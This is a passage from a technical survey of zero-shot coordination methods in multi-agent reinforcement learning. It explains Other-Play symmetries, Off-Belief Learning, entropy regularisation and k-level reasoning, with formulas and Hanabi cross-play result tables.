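The first section described a symmetry as a relabelling that leaves the task unchanged. Formally, a symmetry $\phi$ consists of three one-to-one maps, which rearrange the states, the actions and the observations. It must satisfy these conditions for all states $s$ and $s'$, joint actions $a$, observations $o$ and agents $i$:

$$P(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), \phi(a)) = P(s' \mid s, a)$$

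$$R(\phi(s), \phi(a)) = R(s, a)$$

$$O(\phi(o) \mid \phi(s), \phi(a), i) = O(o \mid s, a, i)$$

Here $O$ gives the probability of each observation. Relabelled moves must therefore have the same consequences, rewards and observations as the originals, up to relabelling. The starting states must also keep their probabilities. Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot in a square room with its goal at the centre. Flipping the map from left to right is a symmetry if the commands "left" and "right" are also swapped. The same flip would not be a symmetry if the goal were near the left wall.

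In the lever game, any rearrangement of the nine equal levers is a symmetry, so there are 9! = 362,880 symmetries, and none of them moves the 0.9 lever. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same idea to explain focal points, the options people tend to choose when they must match a stranger's choice. Solutions that symmetries can swap belong to the same group, and a solution alone in its group is a natural focal point. If several solutions are each alone in a group, the players still need to agree on which one is most prominent.

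A symmetry can also relabel a policy. The policy $\phi(\pi)$ does in the relabelled game what $\pi$ does in the original:

$$\phi(\pi)(\phi(a) \mid \phi(\tau)) = \pi(a \mid \tau)$$

If $\pi$ always pulls lever 3 and $\phi$ swaps levers 3 and 7, then $\phi(\pi)$ always pulls lever 7.

### The Other-Play objective

Self-play training looks for the pair of policies with the highest return together:

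$$\max_{\pi_1, \pi_2}\ J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$$

Other-Play relabels the partner with a symmetry drawn at random from the full set $\Phi$, and maximises the average:

$$\max_{\pi_1, \pi_2}\ J_{\text{OP}}(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\right]$$

A pair that always pulls lever 3 has a self-play return of 1. Under Other-Play, the partner's lever 3 is equally likely to become any of the nine equal levers, so the pair's expected return falls to 1/9. A pair that always pulls the 0.9 lever still has a return of 0.9.

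Hu and colleagues prove that this average equals the return when both players relabel their policies independently. The proof uses two facts. Relabelling both players in the same way changes nothing, so $J(\phi(\pi_1), \phi(\pi_2)) = J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$. And following every symmetry in $\Phi$ by one fixed symmetry produces the same set in a different order, much as adding three hours to every position on a clock face gives the twelve positions again. Then

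$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi_2}\left[J(\pi_1, \phi_2(\pi_2))\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi_2}\left[J(\phi_1(\pi_1), \phi_1(\phi_2(\pi_2)))\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi_2}\left[J(\phi_1(\pi_1), \phi_2(\pi_2))\right]$$

The first step applies an extra random symmetry $\phi_1$ to both players, which does not change the return. In the second step, composing $\phi_1$ with a random $\phi_2$ gives another random symmetry, so a single independent draw can replace the combination. The right-hand side is the return of two players who each draw a relabelling before the game and keep it throughout. Maximising the Other-Play objective therefore means finding the policy whose uniform mixture of relabelled versions plays best with itself.

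Hu and colleagues therefore argue that all designers should adopt Other-Play. Without shared labels, a learning rule cannot favour $\pi$ over $\phi(\pi)$, so it must be equally likely to produce either. Whatever rule the designers choose, a stranger effectively faces a uniform mixture of a policy's relabelled versions, and Other-Play picks the best such mixture. If everyone else uses Other-Play, no single designer gains by switching to another rule.

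The argument assumes that the designers know the symmetries and all have exactly the same game. It also assumes that the partner was trained with the same rule. This restriction matters, because Lucas and Allen's one-sided test found no advantage for Other-Play with partners trained by ordinary methods. Finally, it assumes that the designers share no labels, although real partners often do. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) includes a game with several equally good choices, and the language model DeepSeek V3.2 chose option 6 because it is the midpoint of the range from 2 to 10. An agent that treats the option numbers as meaningless cannot choose 6 for that reason.

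### Shuffling colours in Hanabi

In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues used rearrangements of the colours as the symmetries. Every colour has the same ten cards, so swapping red and blue throughout does not change the game. The five colours can be rearranged in 5! = 120 ways.

At the start of each training game, the program draws a separate shuffle of the colours for each player. It applies the shuffle to everything that player observes and reverses it for the player's own actions. The rest of the training algorithm can stay the same. For example, red cards might look blue to Player 1 and green to Player 2. When Player 1 hints "blue", the program points out Player 2's red cards, and Player 2 receives the hint "green". A code such as "blue means play your fourth card" fails because Player 2 receives "blue" only one in five times that Player 1 hints it. The hint still shows Player 2 which cards share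 a colour, so the agents can still use that information.

Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to SAD, the self-play algorithm described in the last section. They tested it with and without the auxiliary task (AUX) in which agents predict whether their own cards are playable. They trained twelve agents of each kind, using three random seeds for each of four network designs, and ran 10,000 games for each pair of agents. The table's third column leaves out the worst of the twelve agents.

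| Training | Cross-play | Without worst agent | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 2.52 | 3.02 | 23.97 |
| SAD+OP | 15.32 | 18.28 | 23.93 |
| SAD+AUX | 17.65 | 21.09 | 24.09 |
| SAD+AUX+OP | 22.07 | 22.49 | 24.06 |

Other-Play raised cross-play scores by almost 13 points and barely lowered self-play scores. The prediction exercise on its own raised cross-play scores by 15 points, although it was not designed to remove arbitrary colour codes. Hu and colleagues think the exercise helps because it encourages agents to act on facts about the cards and on confident predictions. Combining it with Other-Play raised cross-play scores by a further 4.4 points. The best of these agents also did better with human partners than a self-play agent did.

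Ordinary self-play training sometimes does better than the 2.52 suggests. For the games with people, Hu and colleagues used a previously published self-play agent, which they report averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in random seed. They had picked that agent for its high cross-play score, so 20.99 overstates how well the method typically does, but it suggests that much of the drop to 2.52 came from mixing four network designs. Design also mattered with Other-Play. The smallest networks coordinated almost perfectly, and scores fell as the networks grew and found more varied strategies.

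However, agents with identical designs don't always coordinate well. In 2025, five agents trained with independent PPO, a common learning algorithm, averaged just 4.02 when playing together, even though they differed only in their random seeds. Reports of cross-play scores therefore need to describe how the training runs differed.

*Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026) applies Other-Play to simulated people who each have their own reward rather than a shared one. Some are rewarded for conforming to their neighbours. With ordinary training, these conformists could all learn to make the same first guess before seeing any evidence of what the others thought.

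### Conventions that survive the shuffle

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) describes Other-Play as removing "symmetry-dependent conventions". Other conventions can remain. One of Hu and colleagues' SAD+OP agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling colours cannot disrupt this code because it treats all colours alike. A stranger would still have no reason to guess it. Codes that use ranks also survive, because ranks in Hanabi are not interchangeable. A 1 and a 5, for example, go on the stack at different times, and the deck holds different numbers of them.

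Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, tried to cover such cases by widening the definition of a symmetry. Their relabellings need not leave the rules of the game unchanged. They only have to turn each policy with the best self-play score into another policy that scores equally well. Suppose two players can meet in a café that pays at once or in a park that pays the same a minute later. Exchanging café and park changes the rules, because the payment arrives at a different time. It does not change the total, and "always café" and "always park" are still incompatible habits. (The formal definition considers only policies that also try inferior actions now and then, so that a relabelling has to make sense in unusual situations too.)

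The program learns these relabellings from play. For Hanabi, each designer first trained six self-play agents and froze them. The program took 64 random swaps of two actions and, for each, trained a network to find the change in observations that best preserved the frozen agents' scores. The designer kept the best eleven relabellings, trained five new agents with Other-Play on them, and entered the one with the highest self-play score. Five designers working independently in this way gave the following results:

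| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| With Other-Play on the 120 colour shuffles | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| With Other-Play on 11 learned relabellings | 23.74 | 21.64 |

Eleven learned relabellings improved compatibility far more than all 120 colour shuffles, which is good evidence that colour codes were only part of the problem. The result was much less encouraging in OvercookedV2, the version of the cooking game in which each cook sees only part of the kitchen. The average cross-play score rose from 6.7 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162 to 28, so the gap between them narrowed mainly because self-play got worse.

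### When nobody supplies the symmetries

Learning relabellings also addresses a practical weakness of Other-Play, the need for somebody to list the symmetries. Bullard, Kiela and colleagues made an early attempt to discover them automatically in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021). They studied agents that have to invent signals when some messages come up more often than others and some signals take more effort, as when a robot communicates by moving its limbs. Their algorithm discovers the symmetries of that setting step by step.

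Designers may also miss a symmetry. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained Other-Play agents in an OvercookedV2 kitchen where only one cook sees the recipe. Both their version and an earlier one swapped the two ingredients at random, but agents from the earlier version averaged 47 points in cross-play, while the new agents averaged 116.8. Benintendi and colleagues attribute the gain to showing each cook a view centred on itself. The earlier version placed that view at a fixed spot in a map of the whole kitchen, and swapping ingredients could not remove the conventions that agents built on those positions.

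*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does not need the list of symmetries. During training, agents receive a bonus for entropy, which measures how random their choices are and is highest when all actions are equally likely. A large enough bonus stops an agent from committing to an arbitrary code early on, because its partner is too unpredictable for the code to help. After training, the agent takes whichever action has the highest probability.

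The bonus is already a standard part of independent PPO, so the change only requires raising one setting. In two-player Hanabi, raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 increased cross-play from 15.45 to 24.45, while self-play stayed near 24.5. The best earlier result was 24.30. With five players, cross-play was 0.32 at the low setting and between 21.3 and 23.6 at 0.08, depending on the network. All these scores are for teams of agents that differ only in random seed, so they provide little evidence about play with partners from other algorithms.

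Forkel and colleagues also prove that when the bonus is large enough, training reaches the same policy from any starting point, and that this policy treats all symmetric options alike. The theorem applies to an idealised learner that stores separate parameters for every possible history and continuously follows the exact gradient. An earlier version of the paper claimed the same result for ordinary noisy training steps, but they withdrew that claim after finding a mistake in its proof.

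Too much randomness during training can keep agents from finding the best solution. Forkel and colleagues use a variant of the cat-or-dog guessing game from the last section. A right guess again earns 10 points, but Player 1 can also give up and take 1. If showing the animal deducts 3 points, high-entropy training finds the reliable solution, which earns 7. If it deducts 8, the reliable solution still earns 2, but during training the highly random Player 2 sometimes guesses wrongly even after seeing the animal, so Player 1 learns to give up. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, self-play and cross-play scores matched only when the entropy bonus was so high that the agents could hardly learn.

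The method should fail in the lever game for the same reason. If the partner pulls all ten levers about equally often, choosing a lever worth 1 gives an expected reward of about 0.1, and choosing the lever worth 0.9 gives about 0.09. A high-entropy agent therefore ranks the 0.9 lever last. If it takes its highest-ranked action after training, it pulls one of the other nine levers, and its expected reward with an unfamiliar partner is again 0.11. Other-Play finds the 0.9 lever because it relabels the partner without making the partner's behaviour random.

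### Ties between equally good solutions

Hu and colleagues' argument that everyone should use Other-Play assumes that one solution is best. Treutlein and colleagues found this gap in 2021 by formalising the problem as label-free coordination. An organiser gives each designer a copy of the same game with its labels shuffled. Each designer trains a team on that copy with the common learning rule $\sigma$. The organiser then translates the policies back into the original labels and takes one player from each team. For two designers, the rule's score is

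$$U(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}\left[J\big(f_1(\pi^{(1)})_1,\ f_2(\pi^{(2)})_2\big)\right]$$

where $\pi^{(i)}$ is the team that designer $i$ trained, $f_i$ translates it back, and the subscripts 1 and 2 outside the brackets pick out the player for each seat. The average runs over random labels and training runs.

Their counterexample has two levers and two rounds. Matching scores 1, failing to match scores -1, and after the first round each player sees which lever the other pulled. In the first round the players can only choose at random, which scores 0 on average. If they match, they can score 1 in the second round either by both repeating their choice or by both switching. If they don't match, they can only choose at random again, since nothing determines which of them should switch. Both plans therefore score 0.5 on average over the two rounds, and both are optimal under Other-Play.

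If one player repeats and the other switches, they fail in the second round whenever they matched in the first, and they score −0.5 on average. If half of all training runs learn each plan, partners from separate runs average 0. Relabelling cannot distinguish the plans, because each player keeps the same labels for the whole game and "repeat" means the same thing under any labels. Treutlein and colleagues suspected that ties like this, rather than imperfect training, explained the gap of more than 8 points between self-play and cross-play for SAD+OP in Hanabi.

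Learned symmetries don't solve this either. Muglich and colleagues handled a version with three levers. If the two players pull different levers in the first round, both can move to the one neither has pulled. If they match, they should repeat their choice, because the other two levers are indistinguishable. This is the single best plan, and if a match earns 1 and a miss earns nothing, its expected score is 1/3 in the first round plus 1 in the second, or 4/3. With two levers, Muglich and colleagues' method fails in the same way as Other-Play.

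Treutlein and colleagues repaired Other-Play by adding a tie-breaking function. First, their program rewrites each game's history so that it doesn't depend on labels. The first item to appear becomes 0, the next new one 1, and so on. Pulling left twice and pulling right twice both become 0, 0, while switching becomes 0, 1. Next, a neural network with random but fixed weights turns each rewritten history into a number. Every designer trains several Other-Play policies and picks the one whose games have the highest average number. In the two-lever game, policies chosen from 32 candidates came close to the best possible cross-play score. With fewer candidates, a designer is more likely to have none that follow the higher-scoring plan. If the two plans are equally likely, this happens one time in sixteen with four candidates.

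Treutlein and colleagues prove that the repaired method is optimal for label-free coordination. But the designers have to share the network's random weights, which is the kind of arbitrary agreement the paper wants to rule out. A shared preference for simple behaviour could justify repeating without that agreement.

In other games, no tie-breaker would pick a sensible policy. Treutlein and colleagues describe a three-round game in which the first two rounds are like the two-lever game, and the third gives Player 1 a separate task worth 1. The task doesn't affect the levers, but it distinguishes the players, so they can follow a rule such as "if we fail to match, Player 1 switches levers". This rule guarantees a match in the second round and earns 2 in total, compared with 1.5 if both players toss coins again after a miss. Treutlein and colleagues would still prefer the coins, because "Player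 2 switches levers" is just as good a rule and a stranger may have chosen it.

### When no option stands out

Other-Play cannot help if the options remain interchangeable throughout. To show this, Benintendi and colleagues built a game in which two players must pick the same card out of five after seven rounds of deliberation. Both the colours and the positions of the cards are symmetric. Agents trained with Other-Play scored 0.2, which is chance level, even when paired with copies of themselves.

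Their solution, MATE, adds a form of joint attention, the human ability to notice what someone else is looking at and look there too. Each agent's neural network computes how much weight it gives to each part of the image. MATE translates this attention map into the partner's labels, passes it to the partner, and trains each agent to attend to the objects its partner will attend to next. Over the seven rounds, the two agents come to attend to the same card. They scored 0.87 in self-play and 0.82 in cross-play.

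This comparison is somewhat uneven because the MATE agents had a channel between them, while the game gave Other-Play agents no view of what their partner was considering. But the channel alone was not enough. Without Other-Play the agents made up arbitrary codes again, and without the training to focus on objects, cross-play stayed at chance. In the OvercookedV2 kitchen, where the cooks' views overlap only part of the time, cross-play scores were 104.2 (standard error 17.8) for ordinary training, 116.8 (10.9) for Other-Play and 132.2 (3.0) for MATE. The uncertainty is too large to show that either method beat ordinary training or that MATE beat Other-Play. MATE also requires a partner to supply its attention map, which an unrelated agent may not have, and Benintendi and colleagues did not test it with people.

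### Players with different copies of the game

In the lever game, both players know which lever gives a reward of 0.9. If one player is told it is lever 4 and the other is told it is lever 7, they will confidently pull different levers. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024) argues that such mismatches are normal outside board games. For example, robots from different manufacturers will have slightly different sensors and models of the same scene.

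In this version of the game, three levers have true values drawn from a bell curve with mean 5 and standard deviation 2. Each player sees only their own inexact readings of these values. If both players choose the same lever, they earn its true value, and otherwise they lose 2. They know how the values are drawn and how large the errors tend to be, but not what the other player sees.

Anwar and colleagues convert this into an ordinary coordination problem. They make the true game part of the hidden state and add each player's faulty description of the game to that player's observation. If $E$ is the true game and $E_1$ is Player 1's version of it, the state becomes $(s, E)$ and Player 1 observes $(o, E_1)$. This larger game is the same for all players, so existing methods apply to it. Anwar and colleagues trained agents on it with Other-Play.

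These agents coordinated well with partners whose errors were as large as their own. When one player had accurate information and the other did not, the pair did only as well as two badly informed players. Training with a range of error sizes fixed this in a 16-round version of the game, where each player sees the other's last move. A perfectly informed player and one with very noisy information then did about as well as two perfectly informed players. The training made little difference in a single-round game, because the better-informed player had no chance to reveal its information.

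The broader training helped when both partners had received it. A pair with one broadly trained agent and one trained for a single error size did little better than two agents trained for a single error size.

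## Off-Belief Learning: ignoring the hidden meaning of past moves

Shuffling colours in Hanabi stops agents from giving one colour a private meaning, but a hint of any colour can still mean "play your fifth card". All such codes depend on a player inferring something from its partner's choice of move. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) proposed a training method that removes this inference and then brings it back in a controlled way.

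### How an inference becomes a convention

A hint in Hanabi that a card is green gives the player grounded information: the card is certainly green, whoever gives the hint. The player may also infer that the card must be playable, but that inference is only as reliable as the player's assumptions about how the partner chooses hints.

Suppose that a certain card is playable 40 per cent of the time. Early in training, by chance, the partner hints it in 30 per cent of cases when it is playable and in 20 per cent when it is not. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a hinted card is playable is

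$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.3}{0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.2} = 0.5$$

The hinted card is now slightly more likely to be playable, so the receiver learns to play it more often. The partner then benefits from reserving the hint for playable cards. If it comes to hint playable cards 90 per cent of the time and unplayable ones 10 per cent of the time, the probability that a hinted card is playable rises to 0.86, and the hint effectively means "play this". In another training run, chance could favour hinting unplayable cards early on, and the same hint would come to mean "discard this".

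If the partner chose its moves at random, the two rates would be equal and the probability would stay at 0.4.

### One policy for the past, another for the future

Off-Belief Learning (OBL) starts from a fixed policy $\pi_0$, usually one that moves at random. It trains a new policy $\pi_1$ under the assumptions that $\pi_0$ made all the moves so far and that $\pi_1$ will make all the moves from now on. The first assumption is deliberately false. In fact, the agents' earlier moves came from $\pi_1$ too.

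The agent first works out what it should believe. Let $\tau_i$ be its own history and $\tau$ a full history of the game, including facts it cannot see, such as its own cards. Its belief is

$$\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau \mid \tau_i) = \frac{P(\tau)\prod_t P(o_t \mid \tau)\,\pi_0(a_t \mid \tau_{j,t})}{\sum_{\tau'} P(\tau')\prod_t P(o_t \mid \tau')\,\pi_0(a_t \mid \tau'_{j,t})}$$

Here $P(\tau)$ is the prior probability of the hidden facts $\tau$, and $P(o_t \mid \tau)$ is the probability of the agent's observations given those facts. The last factor is the probability that $\pi_0$ would make the partner's move $a_t$ given the partner's history $\tau_{j,t}$. If $\pi_0$ moves at random, this factor is the same for every possible $\tau$ and cancels, leaving only the grounded information.

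Next, the agent estimates the value of each action $a$:

$$Q(a \mid \tau_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\cdot \mid \tau_i)}\left[R(s, a) + V^{\pi_1}(\tau')\right]$$

The history after the action is $\tau'$, and $V^{\pi_1}(\tau')$ is the expected reward from then on if everyone follows $\pi_1$. Players who act later will also interpret earlier moves as coming from $\pi_0$.

Finally, the agent turns the values into probabilities:

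$$\pi_1(a \mid \tau_i) = \frac{\exp(Q(a \mid \tau_i)/\kappa)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q(a' \mid \tau_i)/\kappa)}$$

The temperature $\kappa$ controls how random the choice is. When $\kappa$ is close to zero, the agent nearly always takes the best action, and it chooses between tied actions with equal probability.

The assumption about the future keeps hints worthwhile. An OBL agent tells its partner that a card is green because the partner will use that fact sensibly, even though neither infers anything from the decision to give the hint.

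Hanabi has too many histories for exact calculation, so Hu and colleagues trained a neural network on games played by $\pi_0$ to guess a player's hidden hand. At each turn of OBL training, the program draws a hand from this network and substitutes it for the real one. It tries the agent's move in this imaginary game, lets the partner reply with the current $\pi_1$, and learns from the result. Giving an ordinary agent the grounded belief as an extra input would not work, because the agents could still develop codes for their moves.

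### Why separate runs agree

The proof that OBL has a unique solution works backwards from the end of the game. The value of the last move depends only on the rules and on a belief determined by $\pi_0$, so there is one correct policy for that move. The value of the move before it depends on the same kind of belief and on the last player's policy, which is now known. Repeating this back to the first move determines the whole policy. In self-play, the argument fails at the first step because the belief depends on the policy still being learned.

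Because the solution is unique, it also preserves the symmetries of $\pi_0$, without anyone having to list them. Suppose $\pi_0$ treats red and blue alike but the solution does not. Swapping the two colours would then give a second solution, which contradicts uniqueness.

The designer then trains level 2 with $\pi_1$ as the fixed policy, level 3 with level 2 as the fixed policy, and so on. A level 2 agent assumes that its partner has been choosing good moves and sharing useful facts as a level 1 agent would. If the partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent infers that the partner can probably see a reason against it. Hu and colleagues prove that each level scores at least as well with itself as the level below does with itself, apart from a loss of at most $t_{\max}\kappa/e$, where $t_{\max}$ is the maximum length of the game.

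Conventions therefore return at the higher levels, but they develop from practical habits. In Hanabi, the level 1 agent hints a card's colour or rank first, whichever is more likely to leave the partner with a card it can play. The level 2 agent learns to infer information from that order, and later levels extend these inferences.

The proof requires players to move in turn. The two cars from the first section choose sides simultaneously, so there are no past moves to interpret, and OBL is the same as self-play. Hu and colleagues fix this by putting the players in an artificial order and hiding the first player's choice from the second. The second driver then assumes that the first chose at random, finds both sides equally good and also picks at random. The cars pass safely half the time, which is the best two strangers can do.

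Off-Belief Learning (OBL) does badly in the lever game for the same reason that high-entropy training does. A player who believes that the partner chose a lever at random ranks the 0.9 lever last, so OBL players with a low temperature average 0.11, while Other-Play gets 0.9.

### The cat-or-dog game

The guessing game from the last two sections comes from Hu and colleagues' paper, where the players have a few more options. Alice sees the animal, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and can signal to Bob by leaving a light off or switching it on. She can also remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal too, which loses 5 points, or end the game with 1 point. Bob can name the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, as before, or give up for 0.5 points.

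Self-play agents use the light as a code. As in the simpler version, they score 10 with partners who share the code and minus 10 with partners who learned the opposite one.

OBL can be worked out by hand, starting with Bob. He treats the light as if Alice had set it at random, so a guess has an expected value of 0 and he prefers to give up for 0.5. If he sees the animal, he names it correctly. Alice can now compare her options:

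| Alice's choice | Bob's reply | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Light on or off | Gives up | 0.5 |
| Give up | – | 1 |
| Remove the barrier | Names the animal he sees | −5 + 10 = 5 |

Alice removes the barrier, so OBL agents score 5 with copies of themselves and with agents from other runs, half the score they would get with a shared code. If a stranger uses Alice's code with probability $p$ and the opposite code otherwise, using the code scores $20p - 10$ on average, which is better than removing the barrier only when $p$ is above 0.75.

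In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the higher levels of OBL started to differ between runs, although the theory rules this out. Level 1 hardly ever uses the light, so level 2 has very few examples to learn its meaning from, and small errors grow from level to level. Hu and colleagues suggest a higher temperature could help.

### Scores in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues trained each method in five separate runs for two players and ten for three players. In the three-player cross-play tests, each agent came from a different run. The Other-Play agents also practised predicting facts about their own cards.

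| Agent | Self-play, 2 players | Cross-play, 2 players | Self-play, 3 players | Cross-play, 3 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 23.98 | 17.36 |
| OBL, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 20.52 | 20.41 |
| OBL, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 22.71 | 22.50 |
| OBL, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 23.19 | 22.85 |
| OBL, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 23.38 | 23.02 |

Other-Play loses 2.4 points with an unfamiliar partner in the two-player game and 6.6 points in the three-player game. No level of OBL loses more than 0.4. Level 1 shows that players can reach almost 21 out of 25 without any conventions. It knows both the colour and rank of more than 60 per cent of the cards it plays. For another 28 per cent it knows only the rank, usually when a card of that rank is safe in any colour it could be.

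### k-level reasoning

OBL resembles k-level reasoning, an older idea from behavioural game theory. In k-level reasoning, a level 0 player moves at random, and each higher level plays a best response to the level below. A level 1 player therefore expects its partner to keep moving at random, so it has no reason to give a hint. OBL's level 1 player also treats past moves as random, but it expects its partner to reply sensibly from then on.

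A related scheme, cognitive hierarchies, trains each level against a mixture of all the levels below it. When Hu and colleagues tried it on the cat-or-dog game, level 1 gave up for 1 point, because removing the barrier is pointless if Bob will ignore what he sees. Higher levels used the light to send arbitrary codes and never found the safe solution.

K-level reasoning did poorly in the Other-Play paper of 2020. Hu and colleagues trained ten levels for two-player Hanabi, and the first two scored 0.73 and 0.50 in cross-play. Later scores fluctuated, with 6.87 at level 9 and 2.05 at level 10. Cognitive hierarchies never exceeded 2.48. Both methods start from a partner who acts at random, which also makes them fail in the lever game, so in hindsight the researchers were not surprised by the Hanabi results.

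Cui and colleagues later made k-level reasoning work in Hanabi:

| Version | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| One level after another, level 5 | 16.97 | 17.17 |
| All levels at once, level 5 | 22.29 | 22.14 |
| All levels at once, plus a best response to them | 23.40 | 23.29 |

The first row uses the same basic scheme as in 2020, when level 5 scored 6.14. The improvement from that score to the first row's presumably comes mostly from modern engineering practice, which Cui and colleagues mention. Their own changes account for the next six points.

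When the levels train in sequence, each one practises with a fixed, fully trained partner and learns that partner's quirks. A level 5 agent scored 22.77 with its level 4 training partner, but 17.04 with level 4 agents from other runs. Many of its failures came from situations it had never met. In more than 90 per cent of the games it lost by running out of lives, it rated the fatal play as good and the safe moves as bad.

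Training all the levels at once nearly eliminated this loss, and the two scores became 23.47 and 23.16. Each level now practises with a partner that is still learning. The partner's early moves are close to random, so the agent sees a wider range of situations and finds less hidden meaning in the moves. Cui and colleagues checked the second effect by training networks to guess hidden cards from a level 1 agent's moves. The networks guessed less accurately when the moves came from ten stages of the agent's training than when they came only from the finished agent.

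Their last addition is an agent that trains alongside the hierarchy as a best response to all its levels, with more weight on the top two. It must play with several partners and can adjust to them during a game. In cross-play, it scores within half a point of OBL's level 4. It does not need a simulator that can swap in imaginary hands, but it would still fail in the lever game.

### Does agreement between runs help with anyone else?

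OBL's high cross-play scores could mean only that its runs all learn the same habits, since two agents with identical policies agree whatever the policy is. Those habits may not suit other partners. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes both Other-Play and OBL as methods that optimise coordination within one algorithm. In the tournament of 128 agents discussed in the second section, OBL averaged only 5.2 points with agents from other algorithms.

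Hu and colleagues tested OBL with three outside partners. Rank Bot, an Other-Play agent, hints the rank of a card it wants its partner to play. Color Bot hints the card's colour instead. Clone Bot imitates human moves from an online games site. The table also includes Cui and colleagues' best k-level agent.

| Agent | Separate runs of the same method | Rank Bot | Color Bot | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
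| Other-Play | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| OBL, level 1 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| OBL, level 2 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| OBL, level 3 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| OBL, level 4 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |
| k-level with best response | 23.29 | 17.01 | 17.62 | 16.59 |

(Other-Play's 22.81 with Rank Bot is not a test with an outsider, since Rank Bot is one of the five Other-Play agents. Cui and colleagues list OBL's level 4 at 16.00 with Clone Bot and claim the best result for their own agent. On Hu and colleagues' figure of 16.76, OBL is slightly ahead.)

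These results partly support the objection. Between levels 2 and 4, the cross-play score between OBL runs rose by half a point, while the score with Rank Bot fell by 1.5. The higher levels apparently learned habits closer to Color Bot's. A designer who looked only at cross-play would choose level 4 and miss the lower score with Rank Bot.

The usual reply is that literal information is a sensible starting point with a stranger. Players who share no conventions can still agree that a green card is green, and people who have just met often begin by exchanging plain facts. Level 1 tests this reply most directly because it has no conventions. It scores about 9 points more than Other-Play when paired with Color Bot and about 5 more with Clone Bot.

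Still, level 1 scores 7 to 10 points less with these partners than with other level 1 agents. Because it takes hints literally, it avoids seeing a code where there is none but also misses real signals. Suppose the red stack has reached 2 and the agent has just drawn the red 3. If Rank Bot hints "3" to mean "play it", level 1 learns only that the card is a 3. Level 1's own hints can also mislead a partner that uses conventions, because the partner will read extra meaning into them.

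Level 2 does better with all three partners, by between 2.5 and 5.5 points. It also assumes that partners tend to make good moves and share useful facts, which is true of most competent players, whatever conventions they use. In the pool that Siu and colleagues assembled in 2025, level 2 also had a higher inter-algorithm score than levels 1 and 4. Literal reading with a little trust in the partner's judgment looks like a better default than literal reading alone. Further levels help with some partners and hurt with others.

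### Work since 2021

OBL's weak point in practice is the network that predicts hidden hands. It is trained on games in which the fixed policy plays with itself, but is then used in games that unfold differently. *Off-Team Learning* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) proposed two remedies. The first trains the network with more weight on situations that a different policy would reach. The second changes OBL itself, giving more weight to errors in situations that arise when the agent plays with a different fixed partner. Forkel and colleagues list a two-player cross-play score of 24.30 for the second version.

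Forkel and colleagues also rebuilt OBL in 2025 on top of PPO, the common learning algorithm from the last section. In cross-play, their version scored 24.30 with two players at level 6 and 24.47 with three players at level 4, while the original scored 23.02 with three. Plain PPO with a large entropy bonus scored slightly higher, up to 24.46 with two players and 24.55 with three. It also trained faster, taking a little over 40 hours for a two-player run on a single graphics processor, compared with more than 240 for OBL. These results leave little reason to prefer OBL for Hanabi alone.

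OBL should keep an advantage over high-entropy training in the cat-or-dog game. When removing the barrier loses 8 points, high-entropy training leads to a score of 1, as the last section explained. OBL's Alice assumes that Bob will act sensibly once he sees the animal, so she removes the barrier and earns 2.

All the cross-play scores for OBL come from agents trained with a single version of the code, but separate companies would each write their own. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether differences in code matter for Other-Play in the card game Yokai. They built 22 versions that differed in details such as network type and learning-rate schedule, and discarded the 11 that scored poorly in self-play. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so the differences had no measurable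 effect.

Wolski and colleagues leave the same question open for OBL. In theory, designers who use the same fixed policy and temperature would reach the same solution. But they would also have to agree on the number of levels, and each would train a separate network to guess hidden hands, and each network would make its own errors.

Suppressing arbitrary conventions also limits OBL. Benintendi and colleagues argue that it is not enough when nothing in the game favours one option over another, as in their task of picking the same card out of five. Suppose the players in that task could see each other point at cards. Two people would soon settle on one. An OBL agent would treat the pointing as random at every level, because a gesture with no literal content gives the first level nothing to build on. Hu and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that people often create conventions with a new partner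 during a game, and that OBL cannot do this.

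## Training with many different partners

Population training lets arbitrary conventions form and has one agent practise with many of them, whereas Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning try to keep them out of training. A designer first builds a varied set of partners and freezes them so that they stop learning. The designer then trains a new agent to do as well as possible with the whole set, hoping that an unfamiliar partner will resemble one in the set.

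### What the average rewards and hides

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, write the goal of the second stage as an average. If $P$ is the population and $\pi_i$ a partner drawn from it, the new agent $\pi$ should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i \sim P}\left[J(\pi, \pi_i)\right]$$

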